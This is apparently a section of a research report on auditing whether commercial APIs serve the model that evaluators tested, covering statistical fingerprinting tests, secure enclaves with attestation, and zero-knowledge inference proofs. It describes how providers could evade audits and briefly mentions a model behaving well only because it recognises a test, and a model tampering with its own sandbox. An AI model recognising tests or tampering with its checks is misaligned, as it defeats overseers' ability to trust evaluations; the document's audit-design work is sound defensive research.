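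"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from summer 2024 that compared 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models with the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints failed, meaning that their outputs differed detectably from those of Meta's weights. With a 5% false-alarm rate, only one or two would be expected to fail by chance. Some endpoints' outputs were further from those of Meta's weights than a different model's would have been, so a large discrepancy isn't enough to identify the cause.

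An auditor who repeats an unusual prompt is easy to spot. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this by taking 100 prompts from WildChat, which resemble ordinary traffic, and sending each to the endpoint only once. They also generate 100 answers to each prompt with a local copy of the model the API is supposed to serve. The auditor scores every answer by where its tokens tend to rank in the local model's list of likely next tokens, then finds where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 local scores for the same prompt. If the models are the same, the endpoint's score is equally likely to fall at any position, whereas if they differ, its scores tend to bunch at particular positions.

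Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted answers from none to all and averaged each test's statistical power across that range. Against 4-bit copies of three small models, their test's average power was between 39% and 64%, higher than that of Model Equality Testing in each case. Neither test averaged more than 16% against 8-bit copies. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training were much easier to detect, at 86% to 90%. This is encouraging for safety audits because such a prompt could do far more harm than 8-bit compression.

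Their audit of live providers also found a false alarm by Model Equality Testing, which flagged Hugging Face's copy of a Mistral model in every trial. The rank-based test flagged it in 19%. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted the text by one position and made the comparison invalid. After the researchers restored the space, Model Equality Testing flagged the copy in 21% of trials.

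### Tracking log-probabilities

An auditor who can get log-probabilities needs much less text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the prompt is just the letter "x" and the auditor requests a single token. The API returns that token with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates, usually 5 to 20 of them. These vary slightly between requests even when the model has not changed, because the hardware and the other requests being processed at the same time affect the arithmetic. The auditor therefore repeats the request, averages each candidate's log-probability, and compares the averages with those from an earlier date. To see how large a difference chance would produce, the auditor again splits the pooled data at random.

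Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas Model Equality Testing did so only when half the weights were removed. They could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, was hard to detect with any method. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with their method would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

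The low cost let the researchers check 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. At six of the providers, with 147 endpoints in total, they found 36 likely changes, roughly one per endpoint per year. The method can't distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or new server software. The researchers don't consider this a defect, because any lasting change can affect research and applications that depend on the endpoint.

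Frequent checks need a strict threshold. An auditor who tests an unchanged endpoint every hour, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, will raise about 438 false alarms a year.

The main obstacle is that many APIs don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, including all of xAI's models and several of OpenAI's. A later detector from the same group needs only the output text. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the model's most likely next tokens have almost equal probabilities, so a small change in the model can change the output.

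### Fingerprints for closed models

The rank-based test needs a copy of the weights, which rules it out for GPT or Claude. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, instead uses the developer's official API as the reference. It asks about obscure facts, choosing questions to which a model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while other models often give a different one. Well-known facts don't work because most models answer alike, and facts that are too obscure don't work because a model gives a different guess each time.

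The auditor asks the official API to propose obscure facts with numerical answers, turns them into questions, and keeps those that the model answers consistently under different prompts and settings. The auditor then asks the official API these questions again to measure how often it contradicts its earlier answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Fang and colleagues kept 224 questions, and the model contradicted itself on 1.3% of them. Because the test allows for uncertainty in that figure, an endpoint would have to disagree with the official API on about 7% of the questions to fail.

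Across 16 commercial models, the method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement came from the same or a lower price tier, with no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, and preparing the questions for six flagship models cost $7.07. Substitution was harder to detect when it affected only some requests. Even with two rounds of questions, the method detected it 95% of the time only once the share of substituted requests reached 15% to 55%, depending on the pair of models.

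Fang and colleagues then audited 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, and seven failed. Six of the seven claimed to serve Claude. On one platform, the answers from the supposed Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the official model's on 47.9% of the questions. Seven platforms sold Opus in a cheap and an expensive tier. The cheap tier failed on five of them and the expensive tier on one. This pattern is consistent with model substitution to save money, though Fang and colleagues say establishing the cause would require other evidence.

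IRIS, the method of Zhang and colleagues, prompts a model for random digits or strings instead of facts. Even when asked for random output, language models produce some digits and patterns more often than others, and these biases differ between models. The auditor collects random strings from the official endpoint and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. A small trial run shows how many queries the audit will need, so the auditor can find out beforehand whether it would be too expensive.

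IRIS can also estimate how much traffic a provider diverts. Suppose the genuine model gives a suspicious string 2% of the time, the substitute 62%, and the endpoint under audit 20%. The estimated share of diverted traffic, *e*, is then (20 − 2) / (62 − 2), or 30%. In tests on 17 commercial models with 30% of traffic diverted, IRIS detected 85% of substitutions using 80 queries, with 1.7% false alarms. These figures cover only the 218 of 272 model pairs that it could separate well. The other pairs included closely related models, and a developer's checkpoint and its final release are likely to be even more similar.

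### When honest providers differ

Zhang and colleagues also compared one open model across several hosts and found that 14 of the 15 pairs gave distinguishable answers. They attribute this to compression and differences in server software. A strict test of equality will therefore reject many hosts that serve the model they advertise.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to ignore such differences. They score each answer with a local copy of the model, using

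*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

where surprise is higher when the local model finds the words less likely. A host that uses a higher temperature makes all its answers somewhat more surprising. A host that mixes in another model produces a few answers that are very surprising. The auditor first finds the temperature that brings the average *z* closest to zero, which cancels the general shift, then counts the answers with *z* above 3.

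Mei and colleagues set the acceptable count by simulating honest hosts in 16 to 19 configurations, which vary in temperature, system prompt, compression and repetition penalty. They use the highest threshold that any configuration needs. For short answers from one Qwen model it was 7, so an endpoint fails if 8 or more of its 200 answers are that surprising.

On 26 real endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, their test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. At 10% substitution and 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It depends on a good list of honest configurations. When they left repetition penalties out of the list, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 26.9% of the time. When the substitute was the model's previous release, served from the developer's platform with long answers, the test never detected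 it more than 7% of the time, even at 25% substitution.

Model Equality Testing did badly in both of these later papers, but in opposite ways. Fang and colleagues added role prompts and retrieved documents to unchanged models and varied the temperature, and the test raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 cases. Mei and colleagues raised the test's threshold to tolerate such differences, and it then caught no substitutions at 10%. Both groups have a rival method, but their results are plausible because the test checks for any difference and can't distinguish a new prompt from a new model.

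Which behaviour an auditor wants depends on the claim. For a claim about what the bare model can do, it helps to ignore a harmless role prompt. For a claim about refusals, a hidden system prompt may be exactly what the auditor needs to find. API-TAIL tolerates 4-bit copies and a default system prompt by design, so a pass says little about whether the configuration matches the tested one. (It did flag one host that documents adding its own system prompt, in 79% to 99% of audits.)

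| Method | Reference it needs | What the endpoint must return | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Weights, a trusted API or earlier answers | Text, several answers per prompt | Under $1 per audit |
| Rank-Based Uniformity Test | Weights | Text, one answer per prompt | 100 API calls and 10,000 local answers |
| Log-probability tracking | A trusted API or earlier answers | Log-probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
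| KBF | A trusted API | Text | Up to $0.67 per audit, plus preparation |
| IRIS | A trusted API and samples from likely substitutes | Text | 80 queries in the main commercial test |
| API-TAIL | Weights | Text, one answer per prompt | Under $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes on one graphics chip |

### Providers that recognise an audit

Each of these teams reports that its own method beats the alternatives it tried. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods available in early 2025 without proposing a new statistical test, and its results are less encouraging.

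In earlier work, classifiers trained to recognise a model by its style could separate different models about 98% of the time. When classifiers were trained to tell original models from their 8-bit copies, accuracy stayed near 50%, the same as guessing. Asking a model who it is reveals at most its family, and a system prompt can make it claim to be something else. Benchmark scores were too close to distinguish an original from its copy. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. With all deliberate randomness switched off, answers from commercial hosts never exactly matched those from a local copy in 100 attempts.

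In one study, Model Equality Testing had less than 20% power against 8-bit copies of small models, and for larger models it did no better than chance once the substituted share fell to 20%. Gao and colleagues had earlier found it strong against 8-bit copies, while Zhu and colleagues also found it weak. The three teams used different models and settings, so it's unclear which result is typical. An auditor should measure the test's power on the model in question before treating a pass as evidence that the API serves that model.

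Cai and colleagues found log-probabilities the most informative, although even these varied between chips and software versions. A provider can also stop returning them. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely candidates for each token, and Anthropic's returned none.

A provider that expects an audit has more effective ways to evade it than hiding data. It can compare incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, send the matches to the genuine model and send the rest to the substitute. It can also use the substitute less often for accounts that behave like an auditor's. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method works reliably against a determined provider, and they suggest secure hardware instead.

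Later methods make evasion harder without preventing it. An auditor can generate new KBF questions and reword them, and the rank-based test uses prompts that real people wrote. But Zhu and colleagues haven't tried their test against a provider who knows exactly how it works. Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which a weaker model learned through fine-tuning to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. IRIS's requests for random digits look especially easy to recognise, since few customers send dozens of them.

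Developers have less reason than resellers to cheat in this way, because exposure would harm them more. But even an honest developer may treat an auditor's account differently. OpenAI's Astra, for example, refuses more requests from flagged users. Auditors should spread their queries over several ordinary accounts, as far as the terms on benchmarking allow.

### What matching answers leave open

*Real Money, Fake Models* warns that when an endpoint passes Model Equality Testing, the result "should not be interpreted as certifying faithful serving", because the test covers only the prompts the auditor sent. An audit with a few hundred ordinary prompts would probably miss a filter that no longer blocks one rare kind of request.

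How much this matters depends on what has changed. New weights tend to affect every answer a little, which is why Gao and colleagues could use Wikipedia prompts to detect training on code. A new system prompt also reaches every request. A filter acts only on the requests that trigger it, so the response to the prompt "x" will look the same whether the filter is strict, loose or absent. To check filters, auditors have to send requests that are only just allowed or only just forbidden, and repeat the original safety test if they can.

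A few hundred queries can't reliably show whether a rare failure has become more common, even when the weights have changed. A sensitive test can also detect a single step of fine-tuning that changed nothing important. Detecting a change is a good reason to repeat the safety test, but it isn't evidence that the system has become dangerous.

Auditing the API can also miss changes to the product most people use. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. Someone who monitored only xAI's API might not have noticed these changes.

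### Comparing the test endpoint with the public API

For closed models, KBF and IRIS treat the developer's official API as the genuine reference. They can show that a reseller's API differs from it, but not that the official API serves the model evaluators tested before release.

Evaluators could supply the missing reference themselves, because they have used the tested model. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference can be the same API at an earlier time, and the same reasoning applies to a pre-release endpoint. Before their access ends, evaluators would record several answers to each of a few hundred prompts. They would repeat this on at least one other day to learn how much an unchanged system varies. After launch, they would send the same prompts with the same settings to the public API and test for a difference.

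Model Equality Testing suits this design because it needs only text and stored answers. KBF questions would also work, as would log-probabilities if both endpoints return them. The rank-based test and API-TAIL would not work because they need the model's weights, which evaluators don't have. The check might take a few thousand queries, which is very few for a test that lasts weeks.

The developer would have to give the evaluators the launch configuration for at least a day or two before release. A helpful-only model, or one without its usual system prompt, will differ from the product by design, so comparing it with the product would only confirm that difference. This access should be easy to grant, because the public will soon have the same system. The developer would also have to let the evaluators keep the recorded answers, which may conflict with rules about deleting test data.

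False alarms are likely at first, because a developer may run the pre-release endpoint on different chips from the public service, or on servers with much less traffic. Recording answers through each platform that will offer the model would show how much these differences affect the answers.

Keeping the recorded prompts secret from the developer is harder, because the pre-release endpoint runs on the developer's computers. The developer can see every prompt the evaluators record and could, in principle, give those prompts special treatment after launch. Hiding them among thousands of ordinary test questions would help. Alternatively, the developer could keep the tested version available after launch, so that evaluators could send new prompts to both versions on the same day. But a dishonest developer could then serve the released model under both names, and the answers would match. The answers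 recorded before launch guard against this, so the strongest version of the design uses both the recorded answers and the same-day comparison.

The comparison is most useful when a developer claims that the tested and released models are identical, as Anthropic did for the main evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7. A match would make such a claim considerably more credible, at least regarding the weights. A mismatch adds no information if the developer has already said that it trained the model further. Repeating the comparison every month would also provide evidence on the persistence premise, and would require only queries to the public API.

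The experiments above compare public endpoints with downloadable weights, official APIs or the endpoints' own earlier answers. None compares a pre-release test endpoint with the public API after launch. An evaluator may have done so without publishing the result.

The closest published proposal is SUMMARK, described in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and designed for audits in which the provider cooperates. Before launch, the auditor chooses a secret set of words for each model and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in the short summaries of its reasoning that users see. After launch, the auditor counts the secret words in the published summaries and checks whether there are as many as the claimed model should produce. This step doesn't require access to the provider's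 servers, and the add-on barely changes the model's answers.

SUMMARK checks only the summary, so a provider could generate the summary with the approved model and the answer with a cheaper one. It also defines a model's identity as its family and size, so it could reveal that a provider has swapped a large model for a small one. But it isn't designed to distinguish a tested checkpoint from a release with the same name and size that has had another month of training.

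## Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

Comparing an API's answers with those of the tested model can give some evidence of whether the API serves that model, but a provider who expects the comparison can evade it. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can give stronger evidence because they tie an answer to one exact set of weights. They can do this without revealing the weights, so an evaluator can also use them during the test to examine a model it never holds. The evaluator can also use them to hide the test questions from the developer.

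### Secrets on both sides

Developers have good reasons to protect their weights, as evaluators do to protect their tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call protecting both "mutual privacy" and argue that outside evaluation of proprietary systems needs it. Without it, either the developer risks exposing its weights by handing over the model, or the evaluator risks exposing its tests by sending every question to the developer's servers in plain text.

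If an evaluator's questions get into training data, later models may score well because they were trained on them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite two studies of this problem in *Double Blind Evals*. One found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in roughly half of 31 models, and the other found that leaks inflated larger models' scores more than smaller models'. Developers can promise not to store an evaluator's prompts, but the evaluator can't check this, and an honest developer may still leak them by accident. Some questions are also sensitive. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) think hidden tests will be particularly important in cybersecurity and for government bodies, as they write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

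### From a hash to a signed report

A developer can commit to a model by publishing a hash of its weights, which ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. But a published hash doesn't show which weights a server has loaded, because a dishonest provider could serve one model and quote the hash of another. Showing this requires a mechanism that hashes the loaded weights on the server itself and reports the result truthfully.

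A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor, and the processor derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine processor.

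Remote attestation uses that key to sign a report on the enclave's software for someone elsewhere to check. The enclave hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the application, and the chip signs the list of hashes. The recipient compares the hashes with the expected values. This only helps if the recipient knows which software each hash stands for. If the source code is public and compiling it always produces the same file, anyone can compute the expected hash themselves. The recipient also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed report, so the operator can't reuse an old one.

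Enclaves reduce the need for trust but don't remove it. According to Trask and colleagues, the guarantee holds unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that covers both the test and the product, and built a prototype. It works like this:

1. An enclave starts from a published software image and creates a new pair of keys. The chip signs a report that contains the image's hash and the public key.
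2. The developer and the evaluator each check the report. The developer then encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them, and the evaluator does the same with the test questions and scoring code.
3. The enclave decrypts both, computes their hashes and runs the test in a sandbox, so neither side's files can interfere with the rest of the enclave.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes to one overall score. The statement goes into a transparency log, a public record that anyone can consult.
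5. When the product launches, a new enclave fetches that statement. The developer loads the model, and the enclave stops if the model's hash doesn't match.
6. Each answer that a customer receives comes with a signature linking the model, the score, the prompt and the answer.

Version records lack the last two steps, which let customers check the model themselves. A customer could also take a harmful answer and its signature to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

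The prototype's enclave had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B. In an optional first stage of their protocol, an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement that the copy came from the original. The developer can then serve the original and cite the copy's test results. But the signature doesn't prove that the copy behaves like the original. In the prototype, the copy scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the uncompressed model scored 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in.

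### What the signature covers

| Part | Does the signature cover it? |
|---|---|
| Software inside the enclave | Yes, in the form in which it was loaded |
| Weights | Yes, if the enclave hashes them |
| Test questions and scoring code | Yes, by their hash, which doesn't reveal them |
| System prompt | Only if it belongs to the measured software or the enclave hashes it separately |
| Filters | Only if they run inside a measured enclave |
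| Routing | Only for answers that carry a signature |
| Tools and web pages | No, because their content comes from outside |
| Whether the test was any good | No |

A signature that covers only the weights helps show that the tested and deployed models have the same weights, but not that they are configured the same way. If a classifier runs on a separate server, the developer can loosen it without changing any hash. To make such changes detectable, the developer could put the system prompt and filters inside the enclave and publish their hashes. Every change would then alter the signed report, so outsiders could have detected even Anthropic's short-lived instruction about brief replies within hours. Developers may dislike this because they change these parts often.

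Customers can detect that a request was sent to another model only if they check every answer, because the enclave's attestation doesn't cover requests that never reach it. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, customers encrypt their prompts so that only the enclave can read them, so nobody can add hidden instructions on the way.

A matching hash also doesn't show that the software works properly. An enclave running the software that caused Anthropic's 2025 word-selection fault would have signed the bad answers along with the good ones. And if a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, a signed score is as misleading as an unsigned one.

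Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could stop a model that tampers with its own sandbox, because the hash would no longer match. But by their account, the enclave hashes software as it loads. It would therefore miss a later change unless it hashed the software again.

### What enclaves cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on ordinary processors, because the enclave technology they used didn't support graphics chips (GPUs).

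| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, four processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave costs about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. Most of the increase comes from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, and the enclave itself only roughly doubles the cost. The paper's introduction gives the increase as 21.7 times, but by its own figures that compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave.

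NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support enclaves, and NVIDIA estimated in 2023 that they slow it down by less than 5%. But Schnabl and colleagues expected a finished system on such chips to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use. The pilots described below used H100s, but their reports repeat NVIDIA's figure and include no measurements of their own.

### Pilots with stand-ins and with real secrets

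OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with data without seeing it, has run most of the pilots. Its early pilots involved social media. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* describes a 2023 project that gave outside researchers access to the French video platform Dailymotion, and similar projects at Twitter and LinkedIn.

In 2024 OpenMined ran a pilot of secure enclaves for AI evaluation with Anthropic and UK AISI (then the UK AI Safety Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. But the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test was five rows of a public biology dataset. Neither side had real secrets to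 protect, so the pilot mainly tested the procedure. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot fell short for this reason.

The next pilot, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, used real secrets. Two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from the reserve set of the AILuminate benchmark, which no model had processed before. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore AISI used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The enclave hid the prompts and answers from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

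Each side's code may also contain secrets, but both sides are supposed to inspect all the code before it runs. OpenMined's solution is to let each side hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. For example, they can multiply two tables of numbers but can't send data over a network. The enclave automatically checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions.

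Google's model relied on proprietary functions that were too much work to replace, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders can't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, and that Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report. The evaluators were therefore trying to hide their prompts from a company that was the developer, the cloud provider and part of the verification process. The pilot should still make accidental leaks into training data much less likely, but its protection against a deliberate attempt by Google to read the prompts is weaker than the paper's phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests.

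The paper reports no test scores. It also describes no step linking the weights in the enclave to those behind Google's public API, so the pilot addressed how to test a hidden model but not how to prove which model customers get.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. The center's parent agency, NIST, wants the results to inform voluntary standards.

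Some production services already use attestation, mainly to protect customers' data. Schnabl and colleagues compare their published software images with those of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a setup where the model's owner checks the enclave before releasing the key to the weights, and the user checks it before sending data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on protecting both the company's model weights and its users' data. A service like this already has most of what it needs to prove which model it runs, but the developer would still have to publish the hash of the weights and have evaluators test a model with the same hash.

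Large models are harder to test in secure enclaves. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100, but the biggest models need many GPUs. Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as their next step. The 2024 pilot team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster might reveal information about the model.

### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret information behind it. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights once, then attaches a proof to an answer showing that those weights produce that answer from a given prompt. Anyone who has the commitment, the prompt and the answer can check the proof without having to trust a chip.

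Checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*, where each is a table with *n* rows and *n* columns. Repeating the multiplication takes about *n*³ steps. A checker can instead pick a random list of numbers *r* and test whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

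which takes about 3*n*² steps. For *n* = 4,096, that is 50 million steps instead of 69 billion. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number *p*, a wrong *C* passes with a probability of at most 1/*p*.

Zero-knowledge systems build on checks like this, but the checker never sees the tables. The prover first commits to all the numbers in the calculation, then answers random questions about them. A hash of those commitments generates the questions, so the prover can't choose them, and anyone can check the proof later.

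Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for language models. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), proving one step of a model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) later produced a proof for GPT-2, a model hundreds of times larger, in about 22 seconds. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of a model with 32 billion parameters.

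In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

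| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds for one step | 0.7 MB | 2.7 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 tokens per second | 19 MB | 17 seconds |

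The teams used different hardware, so the speeds aren't strictly comparable. Sable doesn't hide the weights completely. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs and recommends the system for open models.

FlashProve still needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software takes to process the same text. Proving every answer would be too expensive, but a provider can prove only some of them. South and colleagues propose "predict, then prove", in which the customer gets the answer at once and the provider proves it later, perhaps only when someone challenges it. If outsiders picked one answer in a thousand at random, proving those answers would add about 7% to 9% to the provider's GPU time. If the provider had secretly sent 1% of a million daily requests to another model, the chance that 1,000 random challenges would all miss those requests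 is about 1 in 23,000. This works only if the provider doesn't know in advance which answers it will have to prove.

Evaluators could also ask for proof of a test result. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system that proves how a committed checkpoint performs on an evaluation that an auditor chooses. For a 512-token test, proving time rose from 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

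FlashProve is a research prototype, and Anthropic hasn't announced any plan to use it for Claude. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of text, far less than a long conversation. By default, a proof covers only the last token, though a looser check covers the whole reply. The team verified the protocol with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but they haven't verified the fast code that people would run.

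### Why rounding gets in the way

Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. On GPUs, the order depends on the workload, so the same weights and prompt can produce slightly different numbers. If that changes one token, every later token can change too.

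A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right result, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests on Wikipedia text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 disagreed with the original on the most likely next token at 13.7% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard benchmarks.

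FlashProve's whole-number version of the model disagreed with the original at 6.8% of token positions in one set of texts. If disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match at every token only about once in 1,100 attempts. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version at every token. An honest provider who serves the original model would therefore fail a check that requires every token to match.

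The provider would have to serve the whole-number version to customers. Evaluators would have to test that version too, because otherwise the proof would tie customers' answers to a model similar but not identical to the one tested. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove answers from ordinary floating-point systems, including ones that choose words at random. That would remove the need for a whole-number version, but the paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its example with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

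Enclaves avoid the difficulty altogether. The chip signs whatever the measured software computed, and nobody has to reproduce the numbers.

### Checking part of the computation

Methods that need less computation provide somewhat less certainty. In TOPLOC, which Solberg describes, the provider saves a compact summary of the model's activations while the model answers. A verifier who has the weights repeats the calculation and checks whether the two summaries roughly agree, since rounding can cause small differences. Customers of a closed model can't do this, but a regulator or an enclave with a copy of the weights could.

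*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes that the provider commit to all the numbers in the calculation by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. The provider can then reveal one number out of a billion and show that it belongs to the commitment by sending about 30 hashes. The verifier asks the provider to reveal the numbers along one path through the network and checks that each follows from the ones before it. Committing to the calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds and verification about 12 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove an inference by a 7-billion-parameter model.

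A check of one path should easily catch a provider who used a different model, because nearly every number would be wrong. It is less likely to catch a small alteration that affects only a few numbers. Each check also reveals some of the weights, so repeated checks suit open models better than closed ones.

Some customers already use methods that hide their prompts from the provider through encryption or by splitting the work among several computers. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) argues that these methods can also provide verification with little extra computation. Because the privacy methods are slow, this mainly helps people who already need the privacy.

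### What permitted outputs reveal

An enclave hides the weights in memory, but it has to release some result for the test to be useful, and how much that reveals about the weights depends on the result. A test with 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible total scores, so the score contains about 10 bits of information. A model with 400 billion weights at four bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits. An evaluator who receives only the score therefore learns almost nothing about the weights.

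Full answers reveal more because they make distillation possible. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that customers could still extract information about the model through their prompts, as they can with any API. Anthropic warns that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof might also leak information about the weights. FlashProve's proofs don't hide the model's architecture.

The risk is greatest when evaluators want the activations and other internal signals discussed earlier. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 ICML paper, proposes a standard interface for this kind of access. The model would run in an enclave, and evaluators could request particular kinds of analysis but not the raw weights. A separate control would limit what leaves the enclave. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production, but developers still have to build and test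 the interface. If the interface's limits are too strict, evaluators will lose the detail they need.

### When the provider owns the machines

Enclaves are meant to protect secrets even from the computer's owner. In a deployed product, that owner is usually the developer or its cloud partner, who can examine the hardware for years and might benefit from a false signature. Schnabl and colleagues rely on isolation and encrypted memory to stop physical attacks, but also cite several weaknesses researchers have found in enclaves. If anyone extracts a chip's secret keys, its signatures can no longer serve as evidence.

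Updates help with some of these weaknesses. Attestation reports include the firmware version, so a customer can reject a machine that lacks the latest fix. Updates work less well for flaws in the hardware itself.

Hosting the test in a neutral data centre can also help, since the enclave doesn't have to belong to the developer or the evaluator. The ICML paper describes three arrangements that divide trust differently among the parties. A neutral host is much less practical for a popular product, which may run on many thousands of GPUs in the developer's own buildings.

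Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the test on enclaves from different manufacturers. If two kinds of enclave each had an independent 5% chance of being broken, an attacker would have a 0.25% chance of forging the result on both. But the weights and test questions would now be in two places, and the chance of a leak from at least one would rise to almost 10%. Repetition therefore makes sense when a false result would do more harm than a leak, as with a public test of an open model.

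A large developer that broke into its own enclaves would be committing deliberate fraud, and several employees would probably have to know. The known mismatches between tested and served models had much more ordinary causes, such as a later checkpoint or misrouted requests. Attestation can expose many mistakes of this kind even if the hardware couldn't withstand a determined attack. To detect deliberate fraud, outsiders could demand zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample of the signed answers, because a developer with a stolen signing key still couldn't forge the proofs. So far, though, FlashProve could provide them only for short exchanges with a whole-number version of the model.

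## Embedded evaluators, publication terms and legal rights of access

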